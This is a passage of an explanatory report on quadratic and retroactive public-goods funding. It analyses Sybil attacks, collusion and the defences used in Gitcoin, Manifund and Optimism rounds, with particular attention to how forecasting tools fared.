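In theory, this division could be right. If all 612 donors correctly worked out their best gifts and acted independently, another dollar of funding for B would be worth about 0.6 cents to each fan, and another dollar for A would be worth about 25 cents to each analyst. Multiplying these values by each project's number of donors gives $3.71 of benefit per extra dollar for B and $3.04 for A. On these figures, B should have received slightly more.

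Both numbers are well above $1 because the pool is too small to fund either tool fully. Buterin and colleagues show that when every project has many donors, scaling leaves them all underfunded by about the same factor, so moving money between them would achieve little. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) shows that this is only approximately true, and that the differences between projects grow as the pool shrinks relative to what the formula requires. Even so, scaled matching can greatly improve on ordinary donations. With no match, selfish fans would stop giving when another dollar for B was still worth as much as $600 to them as a group.

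The division is an example of popularity bias if the fans' gifts don't reflect what they gain. A fan might give $1 because it is the smallest amount on the menu or because a friend asked. If another dollar for B is worth only a tenth as much to each fan as the theory implies, that dollar produces 37 cents of benefit, and B has received far too much.

The division can also be wrong when every donor has calculated perfectly. Suppose the analysts work for an electricity company with 5,000 customers, and each extra dollar spent on A's forecasts is worth a tenth of a cent to each customer because it makes blackouts less likely. That adds $5 to the $3.04 for the analysts, so another dollar for A produces about $8 of benefit, more than twice as much as a dollar for B. The customers have never heard of the tool and take no part in the round, so the mistake can't be detected from the donation records.

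The analysts could give on the customers' behalf. If one analyst did so, the customers would count once, as they should. If all 12 did, the customers would count 12 times and A could receive too much. Altruistic giving can therefore correct for missing beneficiaries, but only if the donors somehow avoid all giving on behalf of the same people.

A large group of sympathetic donors can also draw money away from a more useful project. Miller and colleagues describe one project that benefits two people and another that benefits only one person, whom a crowd of outsiders cares about. As the crowd grows, the second project receives almost the whole pool. A well-liked forecasting site could get more funding in this way without being more useful.

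Some critics think a fixed pool changes the mechanism so much that the original proof no longer applies. Thomas points out that a gift to one project then takes matching money from all the others. In the two-tool example, one more donor giving $1 to B would move about $11 in matching money from A to B.

Thomas also gives an example with two donors and two projects in which a $1 grant achieves nothing, because the donors reduce their own gifts by the same amount. The example uses a slightly different formula that matches even projects with a single donor, so the result does not apply exactly to the rule used here. Thomas proposes setting the matching rate in advance and stopping when the money runs out. That would make the rate predictable but would also favour projects whose supporters give early.

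Another proposal, in Pasquini's *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022), is to pay projects only from the pool and save the donations for a later round. Pasquini argues that this would divide a limited pool optimally if donors had full information. However, the argument requires an extra dollar to do more good at every project than it does at the average project, which is impossible. Whether any version of the rule divides a fixed pool efficiently therefore remains open.

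### The reward for cheating

A Sybil attack is one person posing as many. If a project's only donor gives c dollars under each of k names, the square roots of the donations add up to k√c, and the project's total is k²c. The donations account for kc of this, so the match is k(k − 1)c. Giving $100 under one name therefore draws no match, while giving $10 under each of ten names draws $900.

With a fixed pool, the attacker takes this money from other projects. Suppose someone enters a worthless Tool C in the two-tool round and gives it $1 from each of 600 fake accounts. Tool C has the same claim on the pool as B, so each receives about $49,100, and A's payment falls to $1,800. The attacker also gets the $600 in donations back, because they own C.

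Scaling down the match makes cheating less profitable but does not stop it. Buterin and colleagues consider a round that pays a tenth of the full match, in which one person gives $1 to their own project under each of 20 names. They calculate that the person gets back $40 for the $20 spent, and that fraud is profitable only with more than ten names. Their calculation leaves out part of the original donations, which the project also keeps. Under their formula, the person actually gets back $58, and two names are enough to profit.

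The rule therefore depends on someone checking that donors are who they claim to be. Fake accounts have been a recurring problem on Gitcoin, a platform that has used the rule to fund open-source software. Gitcoin's *quadratic funding* explainer lists identity verification among the outside services the rule needs.

Identity checks do not stop real people from colluding to extract matching money. As Buterin noted, two people with enough money can take nearly all of a fixed pool. If two friends each put $1 million into their own project during the two-tool round, they would get back their $2 million plus about $84,000 of the $100,000 pool. One possible defence is to reduce the match for pairs of donors who often support the same projects.

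Larger conspiracies are harder to sustain. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each put $1,000 into a project and share what it receives. Each could profit by more than $9,000 in a round that paid a tenth of the full match. But a member who secretly gave nothing would still get a share, and would be about $800 better off than if they had contributed. If everyone reasons this way, no one contributes and the scheme fails.

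This protection is weaker when rounds repeat, because members can punish anyone who cheats them. Pasquini analysed project teams that donate to one another and expect donations in return. With 25 teams and unlimited matching money, a team profits if just over 20% of the others return its gift. If the pool covers only 5% of the full match, about 60% must return it. That threshold is demanding, but a small field where most developers know each other could plausibly reach it.

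Such a field would also contain plenty of honest coordination. Twelve colleagues who use the same calculator might all donate to it because it helps them, and their donations could look exactly like those of 12 people who had made a deal with its developer. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, lists distinguishing healthy coordination from collusion as one of the problems still unsolved after six years of experiments. Deception is even harder to detect. In the discussion of his 2019 proposal, Buterin wrote that it seems fundamentally impossible to distinguish a project that benefits its donors from one that has tricked them into thinking it does.

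## Gitcoin's record: fake accounts, collusion and the defences

Gitcoin has used quadratic funding to give away money since February 2019, mostly to free software for the Ethereum network. A project applies to a round, and reviewers check that it meets the rules, which usually require open-source code and a verifiable team. Donations then open for about two weeks. Afterwards the organisers leave suspicious donations out of the matching calculation, publish the results for comment and pay the projects. In the 24th round (GG24), people donated from 14 to 28 October 2025 and could comment on the results until 10 November.

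The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the network, paid for most of the matching in the first six rounds. Cryptocurrency companies and investors joined from round 7, according to *Social contract of the gitcoin public goods treasury* (2026), a history its author compiled with an AI model and asked colleagues to correct. For GG24, outside partners committed $632,500 alongside $1.175 million from Gitcoin.

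About 200 people donated $13,000 in Gitcoin's first round, which had a $25,000 matching pool. Co-founder Kevin Owocki writes in *gtc retrospective* (2026) that Gitcoin had directed $72 million to open-source software and other public goods by the end of round 15, in 2022. Later rounds were smaller. Owocki reports in *Gitcoin Grants Rounds GG20-GG24* (2026) that those five rounds each distributed between $933,000 and $2.2 million.

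Donations fell further than these totals suggest. In GG24's two public quadratic rounds, 1,286 people gave $36,657 and sponsors added $300,000, or 89% of the money.

Gitcoin's *Case Studies* lists some of the better-known recipients, including early research behind Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum; a major reform of Ethereum's transaction fees; and Tornado Cash, a privacy tool that the US government later sanctioned. These examples show that donors sometimes backed important projects early, but Gitcoin chose them, and they don't tell us what would have happened without the grants.

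### Fake accounts

In July 2020, an account that publicises Gitcoin disputes posted a notice of collusion on one grant. *How to Attack and Defend Quadratic Funding* (Jiajia, Lessa Bernardineli and Emmett, 2022) uses the case as an example of splitting a donation among several accounts to draw a larger match.

By 2021 Gitcoin was measuring the same problem across whole rounds. A statistical model flagged accounts that looked fake, people checked samples of them, and Gitcoin stopped matching donations from the flagged accounts. The table uses figures from Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report*.

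| Round | Donor accounts | Accounts flagged as fake | Flagged share of donations | Flagged share of dollars donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 16,597 | 5.1% | 6.6% | – |
| 12 | 27,260 | 29.7% | 23.8% | 22.1% |
| 13 | 16,651 | 12.4% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| 14 | 44,736 | 35.9% | 28.0% | 19.4% |
| 15 | 39,758 | 23.1% | 33.5% | 17.2% |

Flagged accounts are only suspected fakes, and nobody knows the true number of fake accounts. The best available check is to have people judge a sample of accounts without seeing how the model classified them. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* (Lessa Bernardineli, 2021) used this method to estimate that 6.4% of accounts in round 11 were fake, with a range of 3.6% to 9.3%. The detection process caught an estimated 83% of them, with a range of 57% to 100%.

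The round 12 figure is less certain. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Lessa Bernardineli, 2021) estimated that fake accounts were 2.6 times as common as in round 11, which would be about 17% of the total. Gitcoin flagged well over a quarter. The estimate's range is wide enough to include that share, but Gitcoin may also have flagged many honest donors. In round 13, Gitcoin apparently flagged too few accounts. *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 13* (Lessa Bernardineli, 2022) found that the process flagged only about 84% as many as human judges would have.

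Many of the people behind fake accounts were after airdrops, the free tokens that cryptocurrency projects sometimes give their early supporters, rather than matching money. A person with 50 accounts may collect 50 shares of an airdrop. Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* reports a notable rise in this practice in round 14, relative to attacks meant to divert funds. The round 15 data fit this explanation, since someone hoping for airdrops has good reason to spread tiny donations over many projects. Flagged accounts made about 17 donations each, averaging $1.45, while the other accounts made about 10, averaging $3.49.

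These donations still distort the match, whatever the motive. When Gitcoin removed the flagged accounts from round 15, 26 projects lost more than $1,000 each and 68 gained more than $1,000. Gitcoin thought this was consistent with a few bad actors taking money from many projects. Most projects' payments changed by less than $200.

Detection also takes a lot of work and can be wrong. In round 9 the model flagged more accounts than people could review, so Gitcoin decided not to punish anyone and made sure that no project received less than it expected. In round 15 a reviewer wrongly suspended the Fileverse project. Gitcoin restored it within 24 hours, but Fileverse's team complained that donations at the start of a round can have an outsized effect on the final total, according to *Fileverse Grant Deactivation*.

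### Kickbacks and split projects

A developer can also pay real people to donate. In the hypothetical round between a cyberattack forecaster and a popular prediction game, one more $1 donor to the game moved about $11 of matching money to it. The game's developer could give that donor $5 and both would profit. A prediction game could also offer donors extra play money instead of cash.

Jiajia and colleagues reproduce an open offer of this kind and report that users flagged about 35 suspected cases of cheating in Gitcoin's round 8. Those flags are only accusations. Kickbacks are hard to count because the donors are real and may not disclose the deal, and there is no reliable estimate of how much money kickbacks have moved.

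Airdrops make it harder to tell a bribe from a thank-you gift. DoraHacks, a company that organises programming contests, ran quadratic rounds in early 2021. The organiser of those rounds noticed that projects promising airdrops to donors did better, both there and on Gitcoin, and warned in *Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants* that a round could become a competition between airdrop campaigns. This is one organiser's observation, and successful projects may simply have been more likely to offer tokens.

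Splitting one project into several can increase its total match in rounds that cap the match for any one project, as many do. With a $10,000 cap, a project due $30,000 receives only $10,000, but three copies due $10,000 each receive the full $30,000 between them. Without a cap, splitting gains nothing under the basic formula, because if every donor divides their gift equally among three copies, each copy gets a third of the original match.

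Caps involve enough money to make it tempting to split a scheme across several projects. In round 12, only 10 of 758 projects reached a $25,000 cap, but the cap moved roughly $414,000 from them to the other projects. Splitting can also make a scheme harder to detect, because each project looks small.

Jiajia and colleagues knew of no reported case of such splitting. The closest documented example came in round 15, when Gitcoin's investigators linked 33 projects to what they called the "GO Sybil Ring". These projects stood to receive $250,000 in matching money. The investigators treated them as parts of one scheme, but they may not have begun as one project. In the same round, Gitcoin removed several projects that were drawing the maximum match from more than one subject-specific pool.

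### Identity scores

Gitcoin Passport scores donors on evidence that they are distinct people. Donors collect "stamps" by connecting other accounts or completing checks, and each stamp adds to their score. Gitcoin originally gave a larger match to donations from people with more evidence. According to Giveth, the donation platform that ran GG24's public quadratic rounds, donors in those rounds needed a score above 50 from Passport's model or above 15 from stamps to qualify for matching.

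Passport was a weak defence by itself in round 15. *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* found that 58% of the accounts Gitcoin flagged had Passports, and that a higher stamp score barely predicted whether an account would avoid a flag. Some of this mismatch could come from errors in the flags. Still, a determined attacker can collect stamps, especially if the reward is large.

Gitcoin's defences burden some honest donors more than others. ICDevs, a nonprofit that supports programmers on a blockchain other than Ethereum, tried to raise money through several Gitcoin rounds. Its founder, replying to Owocki's retrospective, said that many supporters were not regular Ethereum users and that the matching system did not recognise them well. The team felt "penalized for trying to build a bridge from outside". Analysts who use AI forecasting tools could easily have the same problem. Their jobs can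 be verified, but many have no cryptocurrency history, and some work for agencies that wouldn't let them connect personal accounts to a donation site.

In a small professional community, organisers have the simpler option of listing eligible donors before the round. The DoraHacks organiser considered this probably the most reliable protection against fake accounts. In a large public round, it reduces participation because people must register before they have seen the projects. In a field of a few hundred people, an organiser could check the list by hand. This would keep out fake analysts, but it would also exclude useful outsiders and would not stop real analysts from colluding.

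### Discounting donors who give together

Pairwise-bounded matching reduces the reward for donors who support the same projects. Buterin's version takes each pair's ordinary match, which is twice the square root of the product of their gifts, and multiplies it by a coefficient, k:

k = M / (M + T)

M is an amount the organiser chooses. T measures how much the two donors' giving overlaps. To calculate it, the organiser multiplies their gifts to each project, takes the square root, and adds the results across all projects. If two people each give $100 to one project and M is $10, then T is $100, k is 1/11, and their match falls from $200 to about $18. However much they give, their match cannot exceed 2M, which is $20 in this example.

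This limits what n colluders can take to n(n − 1)M. The limit grows quickly with the number of accounts, so it works much better against two rich friends than against 600 fake accounts giving $1 each. A commenter on *Pairwise coordination subsidies* pointed out that two conspirators could also get around it by each persuading unsuspecting strangers to support a different worthless project, without ever appearing together as donors.

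The same discount can also sharply reduce the match for honest professionals. Buterin suggests setting M so that the matches add up to the pool. In the hypothetical round, with its $100,000 pool, M would be about 39 cents. Two friends who put $1 million each into their own project would get less than $1 from the pool, instead of about $84,000. But the 12 analysts' tool would get about $51, instead of about $3,500. Even if M were set at $10 and all the matches were then scaled to fit the pool, the tool would get only about $370.

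The analysts lose so much because they gave large amounts to the same tool. Buterin acknowledged that the formula works against strong preferences, but argued that close-knit groups need less help because they already have ways of cooperating. That describes a family or a company reasonably well, but it fits less well with analysts from separate agencies who know one another from conferences and have no shared budget.

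Jiajia and colleagues raise the related problem that pairwise matching can penalise people who donate to a ready-made list of projects, since everyone who uses the list makes the same choices. A respected forecaster who published a list of tools worth supporting could therefore lower the match for every tool on it.

Gitcoin used pairwise-bounded matching for the official results of round 7. Its data scientist Frank Chen also recalculated the round without the bound and published both sets of results. Comparing them can show which projects gained or lost, but not whether the losing projects had colluding donors or merely loyal ones. In their later review of Ethereum's experiments, dwddao and colleagues credit pairwise bounding with a "20-30% dominance reduction", meaning that funding became less concentrated among the leading projects or donors. The figure does not measure how much fraud the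 bound prevented.

Gitcoin's newer method, connection-oriented cluster matching, compares projects' donors and gives more to a project whose supporters also back a varied set of other projects. Support from people who otherwise have little in common counts for more than support from a single cluster. Donors can try to look more varied by giving to other projects, but those projects then get some of the benefit.

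Cluster matching changes the results more than pairwise matching does. In *Analyzing MACI in Zuzalu's Second Set of QF Rounds*, Joel applied both methods to data from several rounds and found that cluster matching redistributed 57.8% of the funding, while pairwise matching redistributed 24.8%. Gitcoin has used cluster matching widely. One round for projects in Asia used it alone, a climate round averaged it with the ordinary formula, and GG24 used it in both public quadratic rounds.

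The effect on forecasting tools would depend on what else their donors support. If the same 40 people support Metaculus, Squiggle and Fatebook and nothing else in the round, cluster matching would treat them much like colluding donors. If a tool also has donors from public health or climate research who support projects in their own fields, its match could rise. A round open only to forecasting tools would have few such links to other fields, so cluster matching would suit it poorly. Donors could raise their favourite tool's match by also giving to unrelated projects, but their donations would then reflect what they value less accurately.

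### Private voting and the Zuzalu rounds

A briber usually wants proof that the donor kept the bargain. Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI) is software that makes this proof hard to provide. Donors encrypt their choices so that only the round's operator can read them. The operator publishes the totals with a zero-knowledge proof, so anyone can check the count without seeing individual choices. Donors can also change their choices before the deadline, so a donor who shows a briber their screen might still switch afterwards.

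Gitcoin's first successful use of MACI was in a round for Zuzalu, a community that grew out of a temporary gathering of technologists. Earlier that year, Zuzalu had held public rounds with the same two categories, technology and events. Joel and colleagues at Gitcoin compared the MACI round with the public rounds to see whether private voting had reduced kickbacks. To keep the donors similar, they included only people with a Zuzalu membership pass when analysing the public rounds.

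The researchers had no list of known bribes, so they looked for patterns that bribery might leave. If a developer recruits donors through a group chat, many may give similar amounts on the same day. The researchers therefore calculated the entropy of each day's donations, a statistic that is higher when the amounts are more varied. In the technology rounds, average entropy rose from 1.25 with public voting to 1.73 with private voting, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the events rounds, it fell from 1.87 with public voting to 1.79 in one private round and 1.48 in the other.

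They also measured how much each pair of donors overlapped, from 0 for people who supported entirely different projects to 1 for those who supported only the same ones. Bribery should produce many similar pairs, so private voting should reduce their number. But the technology donors were about as similar as before, and in the private round for long events, significantly more pairs were very similar.

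The public events round had about 35 projects and the two private rounds had six and eight, so donors in the private rounds had fewer ways to differ. The researchers tried to correct for this by keeping only the public round's seven most popular projects. Even so, people may have supported whichever event was nearest to them, which would produce similar donations without any bribery.

There were far fewer accusations of kickbacks during and after the private rounds, but Joel notes that the community had also reached a clearer agreement about acceptable behaviour. Secrecy could also have reduced accusations by hiding the patterns that prompt them. The comparison therefore provides little evidence that MACI reduced collusion, though it may have.

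MACI does not stop friends from willingly voting for one another. A developer could also get around it by paying people to film themselves voting in the last half hour and counting on most of them not to change their votes. Gitcoin could not share the private round's data, so outsiders could not check it for other signs of collusion. In GG24, 93 privacy projects took part in a MACI round that attracted 7,427 votes, but its organisers had trouble deploying the software. dwddao and colleagues think the method is limited to mid-sized settings because it is hard to use.

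Private voting would do less harm to a small professional community than the matching discounts, because it doesn't reduce the match for honest colleagues who agree. It could also help them, since an analyst could decline to support a friend's tool without the friend finding out. This protection weakens when there are very few donors. A developer who had been promised 12 donations and saw a total large enough for only eight would know that some donors had backed out, but not which ones.

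### What GG24 left underfunded

Preventing fraud doesn't ensure that donors will choose the most useful projects. GG24 tested this more directly than earlier rounds because Gitcoin organised it around problems. Gitcoin divided the money among six subjects, and independent organisers for each subject identified the most important gaps and chose how to fund them. Two subjects, developer tools and interoperability (software and standards that let different blockchains work together), used public quadratic rounds.

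*Mapping Problems to Capital* compares the organisers' priorities with the results. In the developer-tools round, 55 projects shared $200,000 in matching money, and ten reached the $10,000 cap. The best-funded projects tended to be well known and visible to ordinary users, such as digital wallets and safety tools. Viem, Argot Collective and Scaffold-ETH Mobile, which help programmers write Ethereum software, each received less than 30% of the cap, although many developers use this kind of tool every day.

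The interoperability round mainly funded dashboards and data. Malekar's *GG24 Interop Round Retrospective* (2025) concludes that quadratic funding alone was "insufficient for reaching deeper, less visible layers". Malekar would keep quadratic funding for discovering projects that users already like, and fund long-term infrastructure through direct requests for proposals or through experts who reward finished work.

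These conclusions depend on the organisers' choice of priorities and on a language model's judgement of which problems each project addressed. A project could also have received little because it needed little or already had other funding. But the donation records suggest a mechanism that would produce the same result elsewhere. Core infrastructure attracted fewer donors who gave more each, while projects with an obvious use attracted many small gifts, which quadratic funding favours.

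Public forecasting sites such as Metaculus resemble the dashboards that did well in that anyone can visit and see what they offer. Squiggle is closer to the programming tools that did badly. Routine maintenance would be even harder to crowdfund, because users notice it mainly when it stops.

Gitcoin paid for some less visible work in other ways. It set aside $350,000 for a system called Deep Funding, nearly twice the matching pool for developer tools. Fifty evaluators made about 500 judgements, and prediction markets helped value 98 software projects. Deep Funding relies less on popularity, but it needs enough informed judges.

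Gitcoin's future is uncertain. The Block's *Ethereum public goods funding protocol Gitcoin winding down its software division* reported that Gitcoin closed the division in 2025, partly because it saw no realistic path to profitability. Gitcoin's strategy for 2026 included a 25th round in the second quarter, on a single subject and paid for mostly by outsiders, but no results appear to have been published. By July, Owocki was describing the whole market for public-goods funding tools as "on life support".

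A group of stewards is now helping to redirect Gitcoin towards projects that encourage people to take part in their local communities. According to notes from the *Transition Stewards Meetings*, the stewards had not decided whether Gitcoin would continue separately, move to another organisation or close. The matching pool, which held $10.2 million in July 2026, remains reserved for public goods. Giveth and another platform, Octant, also fund projects through quadratic funding or similar rules, so a forecasting group with a sponsor could hold a round without Gitcoin.

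## A quadratic funding round in which forecasting tools competed

In August and September 2024, the funding platform Manifund held a quadratic round called EA (effective altruism) Community Choice. Forecasting projects competed with animal charities, local groups and shared offices. An anonymous donor supplied $200,000, half for members of the effective altruism movement to give away and half for the matching pool.

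### How the round worked

According to Manifund's *EA Community Choice*, donors were to choose projects that had helped with their "personal journey as an EA". Manifund's examples of what it hoped to fund included Squiggle, Guesstimate, Fatebook and Metaculus tournaments.

Anyone who signed up could claim $100 to give away, plus another $100 for each of seven signs of involvement, such as pledging 10% of their income to charity, organising a local group or working full-time for an EA organisation. Manifund mostly took people's word for these. Each person could claim up to $800 and could also give their own money, which counted towards the match too.

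The $100,000 was first come, first served and ran out within hours, so people who had heard about the round early largely chose the projects. Manifund lists 340 participants.

In the comments on its announcement, Manifund acknowledged that collusion was a problem with quadratic funding. It was not very worried because nobody could withdraw the money for themselves, the sums were small and every gift was public. It had chosen quadratic funding partly as a "rallying flag" to interest people in unusual funding mechanisms.

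The rules about trading votes were unclear. One commenter warned that most people would see nothing wrong with two project leaders making token donations to each other's projects, although each exchange takes matching money from other projects. Another had assumed this was basically fine, at least if each person also cared somewhat about the other's project.

### Where the matching money went

Manifund's public account shows 54 matching payments totaling $99,230. The table lists the four largest and the six that went to forecasting projects.

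| Recipient | What it does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the forum LessWrong and the venue Lighthaven | $24,628 |
| Act I | Explores how many AI systems and people behave together | $14,830 |
| Connect For Animals | Platform for ending factory farming | $14,216 |
| New Roots Institute | Trains young people to oppose factory farming | $10,071 |
| Calibration City | Measures the accuracy of prediction markets | $949 |
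| Future-Proofing Forecasting | Open-source forecasting project | $735 |
| PlayMoney | Open-source, play-money prediction market | $615 |
| Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions | Prediction tracker and forecasting exercises | $145 |
| Adjacent News | News based on prediction markets | $120 |
| Forecasting Meetup Network | Meetups in Washington, DC | $26 |

The top four took 64% of the money. The six forecasting projects took $2,590, or 2.6%.

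Manifund lets a project carry several labels, and its forecasting category also includes Lightcone and Act I. Counting those two would raise forecasting's share from 2.6% to 42%. But Lightcone was raising money for its forums and venue, and Act I for research on groups of AI systems, so 2.6% is a much better guide to what forecasting tools received.

Most other projects also received little. The median match was about $480, and three of the six forecasting projects got more than that. Even without the top four, though, forecasting projects made up 12% of the recipients but got only 7% of the money. Animal projects did far better, with 15 of them sharing about $37,700.

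Manifund lists 79 projects under the round, so about 25 got no match. One of these was *Charlie's Forecasting Tools*, Charlie Molthrop's proposal to build as many as 15 forecasting tools, mostly add-ons for the prediction market Manifold, at $50 an hour. The full list would have cost about $17,000, and Molthrop put the chance of getting any funding at 15%. At least one person offered a contribution, but Manifund required each project to raise at least $500, and Molthrop received nothing.

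Squiggle, Guesstimate and Metaculus received no match, and there is no sign that they entered. The round therefore doesn't show how much donors would have given them. A commenter on the announcement thought most applicants could expect $10,000 or less. That would have made little difference to Metaculus, which had multimillion-dollar grants, but it could have mattered to QURI.

### How the formula treated small projects

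PlayMoney received 19 matched gifts totalling $1,140, according to its developer, Case Sandberg. Fatebook received 11 matched gifts totalling $580, which are listed in the account of Adam Binksmith of Sage Future.

The square roots of Fatebook's gifts add up to 72, so its full match would have been about $4,600 if each gift came from a different person and all of them counted. PlayMoney's add up to 139, for a full match of about $18,100 on the same assumptions. The pool paid each project only about 3% of its full match. Paying every project in full would have cost roughly $3 million.

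At the same rate, about 125 people giving $50 each, or fewer people giving more, would have drawn Lightcone's match. That match was 170 times Fatebook's, but because the formula squares the sum of the square roots of the contributions, Lightcone needed a sum only about 12 times as large. Another $50 donor would have added about $30 to Fatebook's match and about $300 to Lightcone's.

A single matching rate for all projects would have given the two forecasting tools more matching money. Fatebook received 25 cents of matching money for each dollar donated, and PlayMoney received 54 cents. The average across the round was about a dollar, if donors used all of the $100,000 and added little of their own.

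The fixed pool also gave donors a reason to support projects that were already popular. A commenter on Manifund's announcement showed this with three charities, A, B and C. One donor has given $1 to B and another has given $1 to C. A third donor has $1 and likes A and B equally. If the third donor splits the dollar between them, A and B together get 77% of the pool. If the whole dollar goes to B, B alone gets 80%. Manifund replied that the effect is small when each project takes a small part of the pool, but Lightcone took a quarter of it.

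### Why forecasting tools got so little

The most likely explanation is that few participants used the forecasting tools. *Calibration City*, by the tool's developer, wasabipesto, reports about 300 visitors in the month before the application. Even Molthrop, who wanted to build a personal prediction tracker, had never heard of Fatebook until wasabipesto mentioned it. LessWrong, by contrast, is a busy forum that many people in the movement read.

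The forecasting projects got some of their support from one another. Sandberg gave $50 to Calibration City and later $100 to Future-Proofing Forecasting. David Glidden, who was raising money for the forecasting meetups, gave to both Calibration City and PlayMoney. These donations suggest that the circle of supporters was small. There is no sign that the donors had agreed to fund each other, and people who build forecasting tools are likely to value other people's tools.

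Donors may also have thought the tools less valuable than other projects. The most detailed evidence is Arepo's *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* (2024), the published notes of a couple who gave away $600 together. Over three "date nights", they each separately marked every project yes, no or maybe, then compared notes and gave the most to projects that both thought stood out. They looked for a track record and concrete plans, and cared less about grand goals.

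Calibration City stood out to Arepo, who gave it $40. Arepo liked that it already worked and that it tried to answer the obvious question of how accurate prediction markets have been. Arepo much preferred this to building another forecasting platform, which may help explain why new platforms struggled.

The couple mostly judged proposals as a grantmaker would, whereas the theory of quadratic funding assumes that donations reflect donors' own gains. Manifund had suggested giving according to past benefit, and some donors did so. Nathan Young gave $110 to Calibration City because Young had wanted it to exist. Another donor wrote in the comments on the announcement that affirmation and encouragement had influenced their choices more than they expected. Because donors had such mixed motives, a larger match doesn't necessarily mean a larger benefit to users.

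Donors could also have thought that a tool was useful but already had enough funding. Fatebook's entry on Manifund listed $1.1 million from Open Philanthropy and a pending application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its developers wanted more funding partly to depend less on a few sources. That aim is sensible, but it gives a donor with $100 little reason to choose Fatebook over a volunteer project with no other support.

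The round's theme of a personal journey in effective altruism probably hurt forecasting tools too, because it fits a forum or a local group better than a site that scores prediction markets. The bonuses also gave people who were active in the movement the most money to give away. Sandberg, a major contributor to Manifold's software, had $200, a third of what Arepo had.

Campaigning is harder to assess because there is no public record of how much each project did. Manifund was happy for projects to promote the round to their followers, and one commenter had shared it with their "whole community". Groups with large mailing lists or busy chat channels had an advantage.

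Manifund allowed people to donate to their own projects if they disclosed it, although at least two people reported that the website would not let them. Arepo's impression was that most project leaders gave themselves nothing, while a few gave themselves everything. One self-donation could have increased a small project's match considerably, but a match as large as Lightcone's would have required many. Self-donation is therefore a weak explanation for the gap unless large teams did it together, and there is no evidence that they did.

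### After the match

The round is weak evidence of what people would pay for forecasting tools, because most of the money had been given to donors who could not keep it. Their choices give some indication of which projects they preferred, but only among those that entered and only for people who claimed the money in time. A round for professional forecasters or government analysts could have a very different result.

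Even these small sums were useful for covering server costs. Sandberg writes in *Play money prediction markets* that PlayMoney's servers cost $44 a month when it applied. At that rate, the $1,755 it received in gifts and matching money would have lasted more than three years. Sandberg later put the cost at about $200 a month, at which the same money would last about nine months. The money would not have paid for a developer, and PlayMoney relied on volunteers.

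Calibration City raised $8,864 in all, about a tenth of it from the quadratic match. Two donors, Austin Chen of Manifund and Ryan Kidd, gave $7,100 of the total. Chen gave $5,000 of that the following year, after wasabipesto had launched Brier.fyi, a successor site that compares how well different platforms predict the same events. wasabipesto told donors that the site would not have happened without their encouragement, to which the match may have contributed.

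Fatebook received another $300 in small gifts after the round. Binksmith's other project, AI Digest, which explains AI developments to the public, has since received individual gifts of $10,000 to $31,700 through Manifund. The largest was about 12 times the combined matching money for all six forecasting projects.

Manifund offered to hold similar rounds for other fields, including technical AI safety, but thought a pool under $100,000 would not be worth the effort. No results from a later quadratic round for AI safety or forecasting appear to be public. A comment on Manifund, apparently from 2026, mentions a $100 recommendation "through Community Choice". The platform may therefore have reused the name, but the comment does not describe how that round divided its money.

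## Retroactive funding and Optimism's rounds

A retroactive funder pays only for finished work, so it can wait a year to see whether people use a new forecasting tool, while a grantmaker has to guess in advance. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, ran the largest trial of retroactive funding. It gave away tokens worth more than $100 million in its first four rounds and paused the programme in January 2026.

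### The argument for paying afterwards

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can judge past value more easily than future value.
2. If a funder credibly promises to reward valuable work later, people will do more of it now, and investors may help pay for it.
3. Therefore, more useful work gets done.

Buterin described the idea in 2021, starting from the premise that "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". A judge of finished work can try the tool, read its code and talk to its users. But the judge still has to guess what those users would have done without it, and a tool that helps prevent a disaster may have no visible results for years. In *Retroactive Funding*, Owocki (2026) supports the method but calls Buterin's statement "a relative claim, not an absolute one".

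The second premise depends on how far builders trust the funder. Suppose a developer needs $60,000 to build a forecasting calculator and thinks it has a 50% chance of proving useful. A funder promises $150,000 for a useful one. If the developer trusts the promise completely, the expected reward is $75,000 and the project is worth trying. If the developer sees only a 70% chance that the funder will still be paying next year and will recognise the tool's value, the expected reward falls to $52,500, less than the cost. The developer also has to find the $60,000 before any reward arrives, unless an investor advances it in return for a share of the reward.

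The conclusion holds only if the promise of a reward changes what people do. A reward can't affect work that was finished before anyone expected to be rewarded, though it may help the team continue. Rewarding a project that would have gone ahead anyway also adds nothing to the total.

### Why Optimism paid, and in what

Optimism processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and charges fees for them. Its software, the OP Stack, is open source, and other companies use it to run their own networks. Optimism calls the whole group the Superchain. Better apps and programming tools bring more transactions, so Optimism had a commercial reason to pay for software it didn't own. In *RetroPGF 3*, Optimism's review of its third round, Cuesta Cañada (2024) complains that people often mistook the programme for a charity for projects in need.

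The guiding rule was "impact = profit", meaning that contributors should earn from Optimism as much as the value they create for it. In early rounds, according to Optimism's *Ratification of Round 4 Profit Definition*, each voter estimated a project's impact and subtracted its past rewards. If a voter thought a tool had been worth 100,000 OP and it had already received 40,000, the voter would give it 60,000 more.

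Optimism issues its own token, OP, and set aside 859 million OP, a fifth of the total supply, for retroactive rewards. This let it promise years of funding without having the cash, but the value of each reward depended on the token's price.

The voters, called badgeholders, had equal voting power regardless of how many tokens they owned. Optimism chose them, so fake accounts were a much smaller problem than at Gitcoin. It was harder to get good judgements from a few hundred or a few thousand hours of volunteers' time, and Optimism changed the method in almost every round.

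| Round | Pool | What voters judged | Projects funded | Median reward | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3 (2023) | 30 million OP | Any of 643 projects | 501 | 45,000 OP | about 660,000 OP |
| Round 4 (2024) | 10 million OP | 16 metrics | over 200 | 13,000 OP | 500,000 OP |
| Round 5 (2024) | 8 million OP | 20–30 projects in one category | 79 | 93,000 OP | 235,000 OP |
| Season 7, apps (2025) | 8 million OP | Three algorithms | 200 | 9,000 OP | 330,000 OP |

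The Season 7 results run to 1 July 2025, when Optimism had awarded 6.6 million OP of the budget.

### Round 3: 643 projects and 145 voters

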